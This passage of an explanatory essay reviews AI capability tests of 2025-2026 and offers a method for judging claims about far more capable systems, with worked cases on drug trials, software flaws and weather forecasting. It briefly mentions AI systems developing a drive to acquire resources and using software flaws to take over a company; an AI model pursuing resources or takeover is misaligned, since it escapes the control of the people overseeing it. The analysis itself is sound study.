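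The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty equipment settings, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote everything up. The people running the test fixed one software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The original authors were impressed by some of this but rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

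The weaknesses were mostly failures of judgement. Each agent started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, unconvincing experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their money unspent. AI reviewers of their drafts noticed many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them.

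Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, also co-wrote the study. To guard against these problems, Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and most of the records. They also repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and got much the same result. The scores were so low that a modest bias couldn't have changed the verdict.

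The result shows that an AI system can be excellent at carrying out research while being poor at deciding which research is worth doing. It is no reason to think that AI can't develop that judgement. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the progress at AI companies needs open-ended research, and how much comes from improving results on a known measure step by step, which agents already do well.

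### How the fields compare

AI did best on tests where a computer could check the result immediately, and worst where success depended on physical work or an expert's judgement. The table arranges the five tests by how people find out whether an attempt worked.

| Field | How anyone knows whether it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | A computer confirms it at once | The newest models succeeded every time, with no one defending |
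| Mathematics | A computer checks the finished proof | GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open problems |
| Persuasion | The listener gives a rating a few minutes later | AI beat every group of people |
| Laboratory biology | Instruments measure the sample after days or weeks of work | No clear benefit to beginners |
| AI research | Experts in the subject judge the paper | Two rejections |

The contrast is greater than the success rates alone show, because every human who had tried the mathematical problems had failed, whereas trained biologists do the laboratory tasks routinely.

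A plausible explanation is that when a computer can mark the answers, developers can let a model attempt a huge number of problems and reinforce whatever works. Quick checks also help during the task, because the model can detect a mistake and try something else. In a laboratory, a beginner may wait a week to learn that the cells have died, and in research there may be no clear sign of failure.

Persuasion fits this explanation badly, because AI beat the experts even though no program can check whether someone has really changed their mind. The task did favor AI, since it took place entirely in text, where AI is much faster than people, and required only a short conversation with a stranger. So quick automatic checking seems to help AI without being essential, and a critic can't assume that AI will fall short at every task involving people.

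Experts' forecasts went wrong in a similar pattern, underestimating AI at computer work and overestimating its value in the lab. AISI expected Zero Energy to last longer than it did. Nine of the eleven people surveyed before the research test expected the agents to get trapped in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. In the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the people with AI would complete the central tasks, about five times the actual share. Three forecasts are too few to establish a rule, but they count against the view that experts always err in the same direction about AI.

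The age of the models may also explain part of the pattern. The biology trial used models from mid-2025, the research test used models from the first half of 2026 or shortly after, and the best results in mathematics and on computer networks came from GPT-6 Astra and its successor. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy, all 68 of Erdős's problems and the research question. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded at Zero Energy and made some progress on Erdős's problems. Separating the effect of the task from the effect of the models' age would require repeating the research and biology tests with the same newer models.

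## How to judge a claim about what a much more capable system could do

In the tests of 2025 and 2026, experts underestimated AI at computer work and overestimated it in the laboratory. Claims about far more capable systems are harder to judge because nobody has one to test. A reader can still ask whether a claim is specific enough to be proved wrong, what the feat would require besides thinking, and whether anything rules it out.

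### The record of AI forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 predictions of when machines would match human intelligence, the oldest from the 1950s. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. More than a third of the predictions placed the event 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern.

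Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data didn't record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column about how each forecaster had reached a date, so I. J. Good, Rodney Brooks and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54 percent of predictions by people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers. The groups seem to differ, but the data are sparse and don't show which group is more accurate.

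In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepts the correction but thinks the case against the experts still holds, because they disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and their task is bad for developing expertise. The psychologist James Shanteau found that experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and badly at unique tasks where they seldom learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive gets only one answer, and may wait decades for it.

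Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is steady work and spending, and people can predict its results fairly well, as games companies do when they announce a release date. Insight is much harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom say when they expect someone to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who predicts when AI will arrive from the growth of computing power assumes that grind will be enough, often without arguing for it.

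A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined five well-known cases, though it repeated the mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts. In 1955, four leading researchers proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. They knew computers well and had divided the work sensibly, but they were badly wrong. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in the field, ridiculed such hopes. He correctly foresaw that ambiguity in language would be a serious obstacle, but went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limit.

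Anyone who chose between them by credentials would have backed the wrong side. Five famous cases can't show how often that happens, but they are a reason to examine the claim itself and not just the person making it.

### Seven questions

The following procedure works for claims by defenders and critics alike.

1. State the outcome and the deadline. Armstrong and colleagues mention a forecast of an "Omega point" in 2040, which nobody can check without first working out what an Omega point is. It also matters whether the claim is that something *could* happen or that it very likely would. They judge it nearly certain that AI systems could develop a drive to acquire resources, but think the stronger claim needs several further assumptions.
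2. Replace "intelligent" with the abilities the task needs. Winning a lawsuit takes legal research, clear writing and the ability to persuade a judge, and a system might have only the first two. Experts also tend to judge better when they divide a problem into parts.
3. Look for an existence proof. If a person, an animal or a machine has already done something similar, the feat is possible, and the dispute is about speed, scale or cost.
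4. List the inputs other than thinking, such as data, materials, money, permission and waiting time. However fast a system thinks, these can set the pace of the whole project.
5. Check for a physical or informational bound. A real bound holds for every system, so finding one can save a long argument about how clever the system is. But it has to apply to what the claim requires. A proof that nobody can forecast perfectly is no objection to a plan that needs only fairly good forecasts.
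6. Ask who would resist, and with what. A river doesn't study the engineer's plans for a bridge, but a bank's security staff do study burglars, and they may have AI systems too.
7. Ask what observation would count against the claim, and write it down in advance. People are generous judges of their own predictions.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions illustrate the last point. In 1999 he published a long list of predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them. The volunteers rated 42 percent as true or weakly true, a respectable score for predictions that were often quite specific. In two reviews that Kurzweil himself commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

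### How much room there is above the best people

People often claim that AI would be far better than humans at things humans already do. Critics reply that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala answers them with research on human expertise.

Sotala starts from the finding that experts rely on mental representations, learned patterns they use to recognize what kind of situation they are in, predict what will happen next and decide what to do. In one case, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire was too hot and too quiet and didn't respond to water as expected. Moments later, the floor collapsed into a burning basement. The lieutenant hadn't known the house had a basement, but he had recognized that the fire didn't fit the pattern. In unfamiliar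 situations, experts use the same kind of knowledge to imagine how events might unfold, which Sotala calls simulation.

He thinks AI could surpass people at both. Machine learning systems can find useful patterns on their own in more data than any person could study, and they may notice signs that people miss. People usually include about three causes and six steps when they simulate events in their heads, probably because they can't keep more in mind at once. Computer models can include thousands of variables.

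To estimate what better simulation might be worth, Sotala turns to the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team in a forecasting contest run by a US intelligence research agency. Its members gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile launch before a certain date. For a yes-or-no question, the contest's measure of error, called the Brier score, is:

Brier score = 2 × (p − o)²

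Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. In the first year, the team's best members, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. That is roughly the difference between always giving the right answer a probability of 65 percent and always giving it 57 percent. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

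Most of the best forecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, and they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than their teammates. Sotala concludes that a modest improvement in modelling can make forecasts much more accurate. His evidence shows that ordinary forecasters are well short of the limit, but it is much weaker evidence of how far a machine could surpass the best ones. He also notes that accuracy falls towards chance for political events three to five years away.

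Machines also need what human experts need, stable patterns and timely feedback, which fits their better results on tasks that a computer can mark.

An early draft of the paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) stated that AI systems might plausibly become dominant within days or weeks. In the later version, Sotala says only that he can't rule out AI systems gaining significant real-world capabilities in a relatively brief time. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the accuracy of superforecasters is no evidence of how quickly a machine could learn what it needed.

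### When nobody has done it yet

Known physics can show that a feat is possible even when there is no existing example of it. The engineer Eric Drexler calls this exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *exploratory engineering* explains that exploratory engineers design things to learn what future manufacturers could make, rather than to manufacture them as ordinary engineers do. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) describes the result as a lower bound on what future technology could do.

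Drexler's example is space travel. In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large rocket, but physicists understood rocket propulsion well. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that governs it:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(full mass / empty mass)

To reach orbit, a rocket has to gain about 9.4 kilometres a second, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much full as empty (e^(9.4/4.4)). Building such a rocket is difficult but not absurd, especially if it drops its empty tanks on the way up. Someone could have worked this out half a century before the first satellite, without knowing who would launch it or when.

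In a passage that Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler* (Overcoming Bias), Drexler says he is exploring the "timeless implications of known physical law" and not the consequences of human actions. His method therefore can't show when a technology will be built, what it will cost, or whether anyone will want to build it. It also doesn't apply to claims about persuading voters or commanding armies, because physics has no equations for them. *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), the Oxford Martin School's announcement of a lecture by Drexler, describes the range of questions the method can answer as limited.

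Even for machines, the conclusion is only as reliable as the design. Drexler used the method to argue for manufacturing with atomic precision, the idea behind Yudkowsky's diamond-like machines. But Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether such manufacturing is feasible or how anyone would develop it. A design can also be physically possible even if there is no practical way to build the first one.

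### A new medicine within a year

Someone might claim that a far more capable system could find a new medicine and prove it safe and effective within a year. This claim has a deadline, but its outcome is vague. "A new medicine" could be a vaccine or a pill for dementia, and the system's standard of proof might be lower than a regulator's. A more precise version would be that a regulator allows doctors to use a newly designed treatment within twelve months of the start of the search.

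The abilities needed to develop a drug include choosing what to act on in the body, designing a substance that acts on it, predicting its side effects and planning trials. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each stage of development typically takes.

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Finding a promising substance and improving it | 4.5 years |
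| Safety tests before human trials | 1 year |
| Phase 1 trials, mainly of safety, in a few people | 1.5 years |
| Phase 2 trials, to see whether it works in patients | 2.5 years |
| Phase 3 trials, to confirm this in many more patients | 2.5 years |
| Application to the regulator and its decision | 1.5 years |

The total is 13.5 years. If a machine completed the first stage instantly, 9 years would remain, so brilliant design alone would not come close to meeting the deadline.

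But a typical time isn't a minimum, as people showed without any superintelligence when they developed a COVID-19 vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Eleven months later, after a trial with more than 43,000 participants, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech for emergency use.

The companies had unusual advantages. Researchers had already spent years on the technology and on related viruses, the companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The virus was also spreading so fast that enough participants soon fell ill to show that the vaccine worked. Of the first 170 to fall ill in the main comparison, 162 had received the placebo. For a rare disease, the same comparison could have taken years.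 The FDA waited for longer follow-up data and gave full approval only in August 2021, so even this vaccine missed the deadline if "prove" means full approval.

There is an informational bound too. If a treatment seriously harms a share p of patients, the chance that a trial with n treated patients contains no such case is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial must treat about 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case, since the chance of no cases is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A clever system might predict the harm from the drug's chemistry, but regulators would need evidence that its predictions were reliable.

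Adding volunteers to a trial can reveal rare harms sooner, but it doesn't shorten the wait for harms that appear late. The main trial of lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, treated patients for 18 months because the disease progresses slowly. Enrolling more patients would not have shown how they were doing at 18 months any sooner. A more capable system might discover an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that predicts the later result. Someone would still have to show that the sign was reliable, although old records might help.

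People are unlikely to resist a medicine as they would a coup, but regulators, ethics committees and volunteers can all refuse to cooperate. Once such a system exists, the claim is easy to test by counting how many of its treatments regulators allow within a year.

A far more capable system with a fast laboratory could plausibly cut the design stage from years to weeks or months. It could also choose better candidates, which would be valuable because Paul and colleagues estimate that only about 12 percent of those that enter human trials reach the market. A year is possible for a treatment that works quickly, if there are plenty of volunteers and the regulator cooperates. But the claim is false for medicines in general, because the benefits and harms of many of them take more than a year to appear.

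### Software flaws and the weather

The claim that such a system could find serious flaws in widely used software holds up much better. People already find them for a living, and AI systems have broken into simulated networks. The main inputs are computing power and a copy of the program, which is often public. The claim doesn't require finding every flaw in every possible program, which is impossible. There are also flaws left to find. Heartbleed, a flaw in a program that protected a large share of the world's websites, went unreported for two years, until 2014. Developers can resist by running the same kind of system first and fixing what it finds, which would reduce the danger but wouldn't make the claim false. The claim would be false if the system examined a hundred major programs and experts confirmed no new flaws. Whether finding a flaw would let the system take over a company is a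 separate claim, which involves more inputs and more resistance.

The claim that the system could say whether it will rain in Paris sixty days from now conflicts with a limit on weather prediction. Shanteau rated weather forecasters highly as experts, but chaos still keeps their detailed forecasts to about ten days. If errors double every day, forecasting another fifty days ahead would require measurements about a million billion times as accurate, which a more capable system can't produce by thinking. It might still estimate the odds of an unusually wet month more accurately, which is a much more plausible claim.

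### "It's smarter" and "nobody knows how"

A defender who accepts all three claims because the system would be "smarter" has overlooked how they differ. That reason supports the software flaws, the dementia pill and the forecast for Paris equally well, so he can't use it to decide which to expect.

Critics make the opposite mistake when they call a feat impossible because nobody knows how to do it. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn what stars are made of, but within about thirty years scientists were working it out from starlight. In October 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb suggested that powered flight might be a problem people could never solve, and the Wright brothers flew eight weeks later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", but Enrico Fermi's nuclear reactor was running nine years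 later.

The seven questions would have helped with some of these cases more than others. Birds had already shown that something heavier than air can fly, so Newcomb had good reason to be cautious about dismissing flying machines. Rutherford's mistake was harder to avoid, because nobody discovered that uranium atoms can split until 1938. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke similarly distinguished experts who fail to follow the facts they have from those who lack a crucial fact.

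Such lists include only the mistakes, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. Suppose experts declare 1,000 feats impossible and are wrong about 20 of them. An author could fill a chapter with those 20, and readers would think poorly of experts who were right 98 percent of the time. To measure the error rate, someone would have to collect all the verdicts before checking which were wrong, much as Armstrong and Sotala started from a database of predictions.

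Few authors mention the Paris Academy of Sciences, which announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. No such machine has worked since, and physicists later established that energy is conserved, which rules out any machine that does work forever without a source of energy. Rutherford had no such law to rely on, only the fact that the methods of his day used more energy than they released.
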